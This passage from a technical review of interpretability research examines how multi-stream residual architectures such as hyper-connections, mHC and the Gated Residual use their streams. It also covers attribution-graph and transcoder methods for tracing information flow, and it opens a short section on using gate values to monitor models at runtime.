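s = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{j<k} cos(x_j, x_k)

The first two measures do not show how much a sublayer reads or writes. If the write weights for all four streams are 0.01, the effective count is 4, although the sublayer writes almost nothing. If two streams have equal read weights but lengths of 10 and 1, the count is 2, although nearly all of the input comes from the longer one.

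Some of these measures are also nonzero in an untrained model. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) initializes the read and write weights of its mHC models with biases of 1 for one stream and −1 for the others. After the sigmoid, the first stream has a share of 0.475 and each of the other three has 0.175, so the effective count starts at 3.15 and winner consistency at 1. Training can then only lower the consistency or change which stream wins.

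### How many streams a sublayer uses

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. Its developers trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues at Huawei ran 512 passages of 1,024 tokens through it and recorded the weights at every sublayer.

| | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Effective stream count, mean | 1.998 | 1.775 |
| Effective stream count, median | 1.876 | 1.542 |
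| Winner consistency, mean | 0.871 | 0.905 |
| Winner consistency, median | 0.931 | 0.988 |

A typical sublayer thus concentrates on about two of the four streams, and its main stream is the same for most tokens in a passage. The main stream changes with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate the reads at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0–21, and streams 2 and 3 dominate them at 36 of the 42 in layers 22–42. At 38% of all sublayers, the main stream for reading differs from the main stream for writing. Writes also spread across more streams with depth, with an effective count of 1.47 in the first half of the network and 2.10 in the second, while the count for reads stays near 2.

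An effective count of 2 suggests that two streams would be enough. To test this, the researchers kept only the two or three largest weights for each token at each sublayer and scaled them up to match the original total, without retraining the model. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would become 0.78 and 0.22 with two streams. The table separates GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with free-form answers, from five multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

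| Weights kept | Perplexity | Five multiple-choice benchmarks, average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.16 | 81.9% | 95.8% |
| Three largest, reads | 11.42 | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Three largest, writes | 11.46 | 82.1% | 94.8% |
| Two largest, reads | 12.51 | 79.2% | 91.8% |
| Two largest, writes | 12.72 | 81.5% | 58.2% |

The model works without the weakest of its four streams at each sublayer, but not without the two weakest. The weakest stream varies between sublayers, so this does not mean that one of the four is unnecessary.

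Limiting the writes to two streams hardly affected the multiple-choice scores but lowered the maths score by more than 37 points. Perplexity was a poor predictor of this drop, since limiting the reads raised perplexity almost as much but lowered the maths score by only four points. The maths score may have fallen more than the multiple-choice scores because the model has to write a long answer, in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but the experiment did not test this.

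*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports a similarly surprising result for the Gated Residual, the Qwen Team's design with four unmixed streams. When models were trained so that each sublayer read only the two streams with the highest gate values, loss and benchmarks after pretraining were almost unchanged, but quality fell clearly after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A stream with a low weight may therefore be needed for something the usual pretraining measures do not test.

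### Stream collapse

In much smaller models, one stream can take over almost completely. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained a 12-layer model with 120 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, and a 24-layer model with 360 million parameters. Most of their tests used mHC-lite, a variant that builds each mixing matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices so that its rows and columns each sum to exactly one. In the 12-layer model, stream 2 soon supplied most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output. In deep layers, the stream's state vector also grew to a much larger norm than the others.

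The researchers then used a crosscoder to find out where the features were. At each of six layers, it turned the four stream states of a token into one list f of sparse feature activations and rebuilt every stream from that list with a separate decoder:

x̂_s = D_s f

Because all streams share the list, feature i is the same in every stream, and the length of column i in D_s indicates how strongly the feature appears in stream s. Alimaskina and colleagues assigned each feature to the stream where this column was longest. Stream 3 had most of the features in the earliest layers, and stream 2 had most of them from layer 4 onwards.

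This agrees with the read and write weights, but it is not fully independent evidence. A stream with longer state vectors needs longer decoder columns to reconstruct them, so unless the states are first scaled to equal length, a feature can be assigned to the dominant stream merely because that stream's vectors are longer. The assignment also hides near-ties, because a feature with column lengths of 0.51 and 0.49 counts entirely for the first stream.

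Alimaskina and colleagues explain the collapse by a loop. A stream that receives slightly more writes grows longer, so it makes up more of the next input, and training then has a reason to favour it further. Zhao and colleagues describe a related loop in the gradient. If sublayer l reads stream j with weight a_j, the gradient that reaches the stream through the sublayer is

a_j · ∂(loss)/∂r_l

so the earlier layers that write to a heavily read stream also get a stronger training signal from it. Neither group has followed the weights and gradients through training to confirm its loop.

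The streams normally start as exact copies of the embedding, so they have no differences in content from which to develop separate roles. Learned Stream Scaling makes them differ by multiplying each copy, coordinate by coordinate, by its own learned vector, whose values start close to one another. In the 12-layer model, this adds only 3,072 parameters. It made the lengths of the streams much less unequal and lowered perplexity on held-out text from 26.22 to 25.65. With four times as much training data, the gain shrank from 0.57 to 0.40. Adding more streams also weakened the collapse, which was strongest with two streams but still visible with sixteen.

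### Does the mixing matter?

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average identity deviation is 0.046 in layers 0–21 and 0.009 in layers 22–42. Therefore, about 9% of a stream's new state comes from the other streams at an average early sublayer, and about 2% at a late one. The early mixing is concentrated at a few sublayers. Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices in the trained model, again without retraining.

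| Mixing matrices | Perplexity | Change | Six benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 11.16 | – | 84.2% |
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | +1.9% | 84.3% |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | +41.4% | – |
| Identity in all layers | 15.88 | +42.3% | 80.9% |
| Average over tokens in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | +0.2% | 84.0% |

The last row shows that the model depends on having a particular matrix at each early sublayer, but hardly depends on adjusting it from token to token. An analyst can therefore describe this model's early mixing with one fixed matrix per sublayer and lose very little.

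Treating the late mixers as the identity is a rougher approximation. A 1.9% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.019 in loss, and mHC's entire advantage over plain residual connections was 0.021 in Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter comparison. The models and texts differ, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale. Small exchanges between streams also add up. If all 42 late sublayers mixed evenly by the average amount, mixing alone would leave only about 36% of the original differences.

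Near-identity mixers also appear in other models. Liu and colleagues trained a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters in three doubly stochastic variants: mHC, mHC-lite and KromHC, which builds the mixing matrix from smaller ones. In all three, the median of the largest entry per row stayed between 0.90 and 1 throughout the network. The similarity between streams followed nearly the same curve as in a model with no mixing.

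In Liu and colleagues' version of mHC, however, some columns of a single layer's matrix summed to 2.0 instead of 1, and some columns of the product over all layers summed to as much as 3.6. Mixing alone could then more than triple the total amount of a stream's content. A median near the identity therefore doesn't justify leaving the matrices out of a contribution calculation.

Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of mixing to the constraint. A doubly stochastic matrix shrinks some differences between the streams unless it only reorders them, as in the earlier example where two streams kept 80% of their difference per step. To preserve those differences, a model has to keep the matrix close to the identity. Their alternative, s²HC, keeps the row and column sums and the limit on amplification but allows negative entries, so it can rotate differences between streams without shrinking them.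 Its trained matrices were far from the identity, and the cosine between streams fell to nearly zero in the early and middle layers.

The initialisation offers a second explanation. In their mHC models, the off-diagonal entries start at about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Raising the corresponding parameter by a full unit increases such an entry only to about 0.09%, so training must change the parameter a lot before mixing becomes noticeable. The s²HC parameters that produce rotations start at values where changing them readily changes the mixing. Because s²HC changes both the constraint and the ease of leaving the identity, its success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that the final DeepSeek model cannot show whether late layers benefited little from mixing or whether the constraint weakened the gradient towards it.

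The best way to test whether a model benefits from mixing is to train it without any. Liu and colleagues did this in three model families. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Design | Qwen3, 0.75B | Gemma3, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | 46.1% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Four streams, no mixing | 46.6% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| Four streams, mHC | 46.1% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
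| Four streams, s²HC | 47.1% | 50.2% | 50.7% |

At this size, mHC's mixing brought no clear gain over four separate streams. The differences are small and come from single runs, so s²HC's lead needs confirmation. Alimaskina and colleagues also kept every sixth mixer free during training and fixed the rest at the identity. On held-out text from the training source, perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one. On a different web corpus, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

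These results are consistent with the 41% rise in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That rise came from removing the early mixers after training, which shows that the trained model depended on them. A model trained without mixers can learn different reads and writes from the start, as the Qwen Team's model does. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview also uses four streams without mixing.

### Similar streams need not be interchangeable

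Two streams can hold similar states even when one carries information the other lacks. Suppose stream 1 holds 10u + v and stream 2 holds 10u, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, but a later sublayer that uses v can get it only from stream 1. Streams with the same content can also differ in importance because later sublayers read one with a much larger weight.

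In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cosine between streams averages 0.404 after the first layer, so the streams are not near copies. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-layer mHC model with 781 million parameters on about 3.2 billion tokens and studied its streams by intervention. They also compared the streams with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when tokens that lie close together in one stream also lie close together in the other. In the middle layers, the four streams formed two groups with high similarity inside each.

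Their test resembles a genetic rescue experiment, in which biologists disable a gene and then restore it to see whether the function returns. The researchers set streams i and j to zero at one layer, kept the mixing matrices at their recorded values, and measured the KL divergence between the normal and the altered next-token probabilities. Then they restored stream i and left j at zero:

recovery = 1 − KL(only j at zero) / KL(i and j at zero)

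| Pair of streams | Recovery with the first restored | Recovery with the second restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Although streams 1 and 3 are similar by CKA, restoring stream 3 recovers 15.9 points more than restoring stream 1. Losing stream 3 alone causes about a third of the joint damage, compared with about a sixth for losing stream 1 alone.

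Peng and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, because either one restores most of the output. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each shift the logits by the same vector and neither can replace the other, losing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. Restoring one then gives a recovery of 75% without any redundancy. Zeroing a whole stream can cause changes too large for this rule, but a high recovery still needs to be compared with what simple addition would produce. An analyst could make that comparison on logit differences, because separate direct contributions to them are closer to additive.

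The model's short training limits the result further. It answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so the researchers measured changes in the whole distribution instead of in correct answers.

### Tracing single writes through unmixed streams

Stream-level measures don't show which earlier layer produced what a sublayer reads. We can calculate this from the recorded weights in any of these designs, but mixing spreads a layer's write over several streams before the sublayer reads it. In the Gated Residual, a write stays in the stream that received it, so each layer's contribution can also be traced to a specific stream.

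The Qwen Team multiplied each write w_i by its coefficients for a later sublayer L and called the result's share of the input

π_iL = ‖c_i→L‖ / Σ_k ‖c_k→L‖

where c_i→L is the contribution of write i. It then compared a 20-layer model with an otherwise identical one that had a single stream, on the same tokens. In both, a sublayer reads mostly from its near neighbours, so the Qwen Team looked at the differences between the two models.

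| Write | Read by | Share with one stream | Share with Gated Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, recurrent attention | Layer 15, full attention | 0.020 | 0.138 |
| Layer 0, MLP | Layer 15 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| Layer 0, MLP | Layer 2 | 0.139 | 0.192 |

Layer 15 reads from 30 earlier writes, so an equal split would give each a share of about 0.03. Layer 0's large share comes through one stream, which receives most of its content at the start and very little afterwards, so later writes do not obscure the first ones. The other three streams mainly carry content over a few layers. In each of five trained models, exactly one stream had this long-range role, though which one is arbitrary. Its typical distance was 10.9 layers, compared with 3.4 to 3.9 for the others.

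With the Gated Residual, paths to the next layer gained a total share of 0.96 across all 780 pairs of an earlier and a later sublayer. Paths over more than 12 layers gained 0.91, and paths over 2 to 12 layers lost 3.21. The average distance hardly changed (3.97 layers, compared with 3.91 without the Gated Residual), so it does not show this redistribution.

The contribution vectors add up exactly to the input, but the shares depend only on the vectors' lengths. If three contributions to one coordinate are +5, −5 and +1, the first two each get a 45% share, although they cancel and the input is just 1. To support its claim of exactness, the Qwen Team reports that the shares of each input sum to one within 3 × 10⁻⁸, but any numbers divided by their total sum to one. A better check is to add up the contribution vectors and compare the sum with the recorded input.

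The long paths end mostly at the full-attention sublayers. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that these sublayers gather early content that the recurrent ones have compressed. The team did not test this by removing the paths, so it remains an interpretation of the contributions. The pattern also shows how stream-level measures can mislead. A stream that stores early content has low write weights in almost every layer, so it would look unused in a table of write weights alone.

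### What depth weights show and hide

*Depth Memory* calls hyper-connections an implicit form of mixing over depth because they add every write to a fixed-size state. It calls attention residuals (AttnRes) an explicit form because they keep the writes separate, so a heatmap of the AttnRes depth weights shows directly which writes a sublayer reads.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) gives such heatmaps for a 10-billion-parameter model with 15 layers, in which each of four streams can read from the embedding and eight blocks of layers. Reads before attention spread their weight widely, with substantial weight on the embedding and early blocks. The streams also differ in which sources they weight most heavily. The wide spread before attention fits the Qwen Team's finding that long paths end at full-attention sublayers, though the two designs work differently.

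These heatmaps average over tokens, so they can hide selective routing of individual tokens, as averaged gate values do. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, as the rank of the depth attention rises from 16 to 512, the average patterns become spikier, the effective number of sources falls and the validation loss improves. The paper cautions that these averages do not establish how single tokens behave or why the loss improved.

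A depth weight is also not an amount. To compare AttnRes with the Gated Residual, an analyst can compute the same kind of share as above:

π_iL = α_L,i ‖w_i‖ / Σ_k α_L,k ‖w_k‖

Even this share does not separate a write's effect on its own weight from the content it supplies to the sublayer. *Dual Attention Residuals* calls this address-content coupling, because the same vector determines the weight and supplies the content. Part of a write may therefore serve mainly to raise or lower its own weight in later layers. A high weight means that the write's direction matches the query, but an intervention is needed to establish which part of the content the sublayer uses.

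Like direct logit attribution, depth weights leave out indirect routes, in which an early write affects a later sublayer only through the sublayers in between.

### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Largest model studied | Training tokens | Use of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 284 billion parameters, mHC | Over 32 trillion | About two per sublayer, changing with depth |
| Alimaskina and colleagues | 0.36 billion, mHC and mHC-lite | 1.3 billion for the main model | One dominant stream after the first layers |
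| Peng and colleagues | 0.78 billion, mHC | 3.2 billion | Unequal, with no stream idle |
| The Qwen Team | 20 layers, Gated Residual | – | One long-range stream, three local ones |

The clearest conflict is that a single stream dominates in the small models, while the dominant stream changes from layer to layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Size could explain this, since the DeepSeek model has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the 12-layer model and more than three times as many layers. If a stream stays dominant for several layers at a time, a shallow network has room for fewer changes. The difference is partly one of degree, because the dominant stream changed once even in the 12-layer model, from stream 3 to stream 2.

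Training length is an equally plausible explanation. The large model was trained on about 25,000 times as many tokens, and Alimaskina and colleagues found that mixing between streams grew slowly as they trained their small models for longer. Their heatmaps may show an early stage of mixing that develops much further with longer training.

Some of the disagreement may arise because a stream's number doesn't always identify the same accumulator across layers. In a model without mixing, stream 2 at layer 30 is the same accumulator as stream 2 at layer 5. Where mixing is strong, a matrix can move content from one stream to another, so the dominant stream's number may change even though the content stays the same. This could affect the early layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but would have little effect on the late ones, where little content moves between streams at any single sublayer.

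The Qwen result differs from the others partly because it measures the age of the content, which routing weights do not show. The same calculation on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the recorded mixing matrices included, would show whether that model also keeps early writes in a separate stream. Separating the effects of model size and training length requires checkpoints from a single large run. If the early checkpoints have one dominant stream and the later ones do not, longer training is the better explanation.

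## Tracing information flow through a whole large model

A full account of one output would follow everything that contributed to it, from the prompt to the chosen token, but there are far too many paths to follow one by one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 sublayers, and information can go through or around each one, so a single token has 2^86, or about 8 × 10^25, paths through depth. Splitting each attention sublayer into 32 heads raises the count to about 10^78, and every head can bring in content from every earlier token. Any practical method therefore has to prune paths, which requires holding some parts of the model fixed.

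### Walking back from the output

One way to prune is to start at the output and work backwards. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) treat each token's state after each sublayer as a node in a graph. Each state is the sum of the previous state and the sublayer's output. They hold attention weights at their recorded values, so an attention sublayer's output splits into one vector per head and attended token. Starting from the final state, they keep the vectors whose importance exceeds a threshold, move to the states those vectors came from, and repeat.

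If y = z_1 + … + z_m, the importance of z_j is its share of the total proximity, where

proximity(z_j) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A vector scores highly if it resembles the sum. Take the earlier example of three contributions of +5, −5 and +1 to one coordinate. Shares based on length give the first two 45% each. Here both get zero, and the third gets 100%. This discounts contributions that cancel, but it also hides the fact that removing the +5 alone would change the sum from 1 to −4.

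On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the routes contained most of the heads that earlier patching work had found, plus some that were active regardless of the prompt. The method took 5 seconds on 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching algorithm. It also needs no contrasting prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text in Llama 2-7B.

The routes do not show whether a vector supported or opposed the output, because importance is never negative. Each MLP is a single edge, so the graph can show that an MLP mattered but not what it computed. The threshold applies to each edge separately, so if fifty vectors each have an importance of 2%, a threshold of 4% removes them all.

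### Building an attribution graph

Opening up the MLPs is hard because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, an interpretable feature usually combines a great many hidden units, each with its own nonlinearity. They use a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input by way of a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this to produce attribution graphs, which break down the model's computation of one output token on one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes essentially the same procedure:

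1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors and the output of every MLP.
3. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and freeze attention and normalisation at the recorded values. At each layer and token, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version as an error node.
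4. Compute an edge from every active feature, input token and error node to every later feature and to the output logits.
5. Prune the graph, then group and label the remaining features by hand.
6. Test the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

Step 3 removes every nonlinearity between one feature and the next, so the edge from feature s to feature t is simply

A(s→t) = a_s Σ_l d_{s,l}ᵀ J_l e_t

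Here a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,l} is the vector that s writes at layer l, and e_t is the direction that t reads. J_l carries the vector from layer l to the layer of t, summing over every route that uses only skip connections and frozen attention heads. One backward pass per target feature computes this sum without listing the routes. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation function.

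For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. With A now standing for the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence over routes of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a feature supplies 60% of a logit's input and a word supplies half of that feature's input, the word's influence on the logit through that feature is 0.3. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but about one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores the signs of the edges, two large inputs that cancel each other both count as influential, which they would not in Ferrando and Voita's method.

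### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out the state first or have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a shortcut that did not pass through "Texas".

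The researchers then tested the longer route in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found on a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

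The change in the answer is the strongest of these results. To intervene on a feature that writes to many layers, the experimenter fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which guarantees that the direct effects predicted by the graph appear within that range. To suppress features, the experimenters also had to set them to a negative multiple of their original activation, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

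### Faithfulness and coverage

The model built in step 3 exactly reproduces the original's output on its prompt, but this is not evidence that it works the same way, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if the transcoder were badly trained. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran several independent checks on an 18-layer model.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next token when the transcoder replaces all MLPs, without error nodes | 50% of prompts |
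| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Cosine between the two models' responses to the same disturbance, one layer later | About 0.8 |

The 50% comes from prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The last figure falls as the disturbance passes through more layers, so the graph is more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

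Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The estimate is their own judgement of a method they built, and they say the success rate is difficult to quantify. Their published cases come from the successful quarter, and even in these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. If errors supply a tenth of the input at every node, completeness is 0.9, but after five steps only 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of the influence traces back to the tokens. The gap is about this large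 in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), whose transcoder reached a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 on 100 prompts.

The unexplained remainder can also be concentrated where it matters most. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They expect larger transcoders to help, but transcoders reconstruct unusual prompts like this one poorly.

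A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent how information moves through the layers. When the model had to produce "Denmark" from "Copenhagen", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1 that wrote directly to the later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the repeated amplification and a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. A long edge in such a graph is therefore not evidence that the original write persisted on the skip path without reinforcement from later layers.

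### Why a head attended where it did

As in path expansion, freezing attention means the graph can't explain why the model attends where it does. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention score. Before the softmax, the score is a product of two states, one at each token. If each state is a sum of feature directions v_i with activations f_i (and g_j at the attended token), the score becomes

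score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features attracts or repels attention. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and pair of tokens, so the researchers look at the largest.

They also wanted to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They avoided this by placing sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention sublayer. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

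In the "Aunt Sally" case, heads at the first "Sally" attended to "Aunt" because a feature for first names matched one for titles before names. This marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names with that mark. When the researchers removed the mark from what roughly 3% to 10% of all heads could match, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". Fewer than half as many heads were enough when the researchers froze the attention of the rest, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate.

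The split explains scores, but the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more compact description by dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

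### Circuits for single prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, centre the trace on attention and use no replacement model. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the chosen logit. For each head involved, it looks for the earlier writes that made the head attend to a given token.

ACC++ splits an attention head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. Each combination of an earlier write and one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, which accounts for competition between tokens. It then removes them in order of rank until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the graph, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

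ACC++ does all of this in one forward pass. On the name-completion task in Gemma-2 2B, its graphs had 87 nodes and 215 edges on average, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version that used scores before the softmax. ACC++ treats each MLP as a single component, so it doesn't explain the computation inside the MLP, which is what a transcoder is meant to do.

Tracing each prompt separately showed that a model does not always use the same circuit for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the two names, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. Across four languages, the heads were often the same but the signals between them differed. A circuit averaged over many prompts may therefore mix several mechanisms. This dependence on the prompt limits what one graph can establish, but here it was also a finding about the models. Because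 tracing takes little compute, it is practical to compare many prompts before claiming a general mechanism.

The researchers had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. By this modest standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest share, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Even Gemma-2 2B is much smaller than the models people most want to trace.

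### Many weak inputs, few strong features

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows what pruning can miss in a larger model, the 62-layer Gemma3-27B. Researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model said it did in about 39% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one.

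They traced this to transcoder features that promoted the answer "No". The paper calls these features "gates", but they are not learned multipliers. They are most active when nothing has been injected, and an injection suppresses them. Restoring the top 200 to their normal activations during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed values into runs without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials.

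The features that suppressed the "No" features were far more numerous. The researchers found hundreds of thousands of candidates in earlier layers, each responding weakly to certain injections. Removing the highest-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activation of the strongest "No" feature.

No short list of edges can represent such a mechanism. If 200,000 features contributed equally, keeping 80% of their influence would take 160,000 nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory, on the grounds that the rest are unlikely to matter. In this example, that limit would cover less than 4% of the contributing features. An analyst can instead intervene on weak features as a group, as the Gemma study did, but it is then harder to say what the group represents.

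Attribution graphs can also miss features that affect the answer by becoming less active, as the "No" features did. Standard graphs include only active features, so they omit any feature that an earlier layer has switched off completely. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with "can't answer" features, which the model suppresses when it recognises a name. They found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

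### The time it takes to read a graph

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Further pruning saves reading time but reduces coverage. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues obtained a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Grouping features by hand takes time too, and single features are often narrower than the concept of interest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Their feature labels could also be wrong, even for simple addition. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

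Software has made the earlier steps easier. The open tool *circuit-tracer* computes and displays the graphs and lets users change feature activations. Neuronpedia hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically. But people still do much of the interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from each graph.

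### Information that passes through generated text

An attribution graph explains one output token, but a model's answer may contain thousands. Some of the information connecting these tokens stays in the model's internal states. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" already active at the line break before the second line. The graph could include them because attention carries information from earlier states to later tokens. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

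Other information passes through the text the model writes. Suppose a model works through a sum, writes "42" as an intermediate result and later uses it. A graph for the final answer can lead back to the token "42" but ends there, because the token is now an input. Explaining why the model wrote "42" requires another graph, and a long answer may need hundreds. The sampling step between the two graphs picks one token from a distribution, so no derivative passes through it.

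An experimenter can still test this route by editing the text. If replacing "42" with "52" changes the final answer accordingly, the model used the written number. If the answer stays the same, the model may have kept the result in its internal states or computed it again. Freezing the recorded states of earlier tokens while changing only the written number would help distinguish these cases.

### Adapting the tools to several streams

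In the formula for J_l, Ameisen and colleagues treat every step along the skip path as the identity. This is correct for a single additive stream but wrong for hyper-connections. In the earlier example with two streams, each layer keeps 90% of a stream and swaps 10%. If a feature writes only to the first stream and a sublayer ten steps later reads only the second, the correct coefficient is about 0.45, so an edge computed with the identity would be more than twice the correct size.

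Recording the read, write and mixing weights on the prompt and including them in J_l can correct the formula. For attention residuals, J_l includes the recorded depth weights instead. In models such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory updates and forget gates of the recurrent attention sublayers also need to be recorded and included.

These corrections make the edges add up again, but they freeze the routing weights as well as attention. A feature that matters mainly because it changes how other writes are routed would then have only a small edge of its own. Ablating the feature twice, first with the routing weights frozen and then with them free to change, would reveal its effect on routing.

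## Using gate values to monitor a model

Unlike an attribution graph, which explains one output after the fact, a monitor has to check every request while the model runs, so it can take only a few measurements per token. Gate values and routing weights look suitable because the model computes them anyway.

### What gates offer

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 2,064 routing weights per token, while its four streams hold 16,384 numbers at a single sublayer and about 1.4 million across all 86 sublayers. At two bytes per number, logging every routing weight takes about 4 kB per token, and logging every state takes 2.8 MB. A classifier with few inputs also tends to need fewer labelled examples, which helps when examples of the behaviour are scarce. A routing weight has a known role in the computation, since it scales what a sublayer reads or writes, whereas a probe trained on the states may rely on a direction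 the model never uses.

### What a multiplier leaves out

A gate's value determines how much information passes through but doesn't identify what that information is. For example, a write weight of 1.6 amplifies the sublayer's output whether it relates to poisons or baking.

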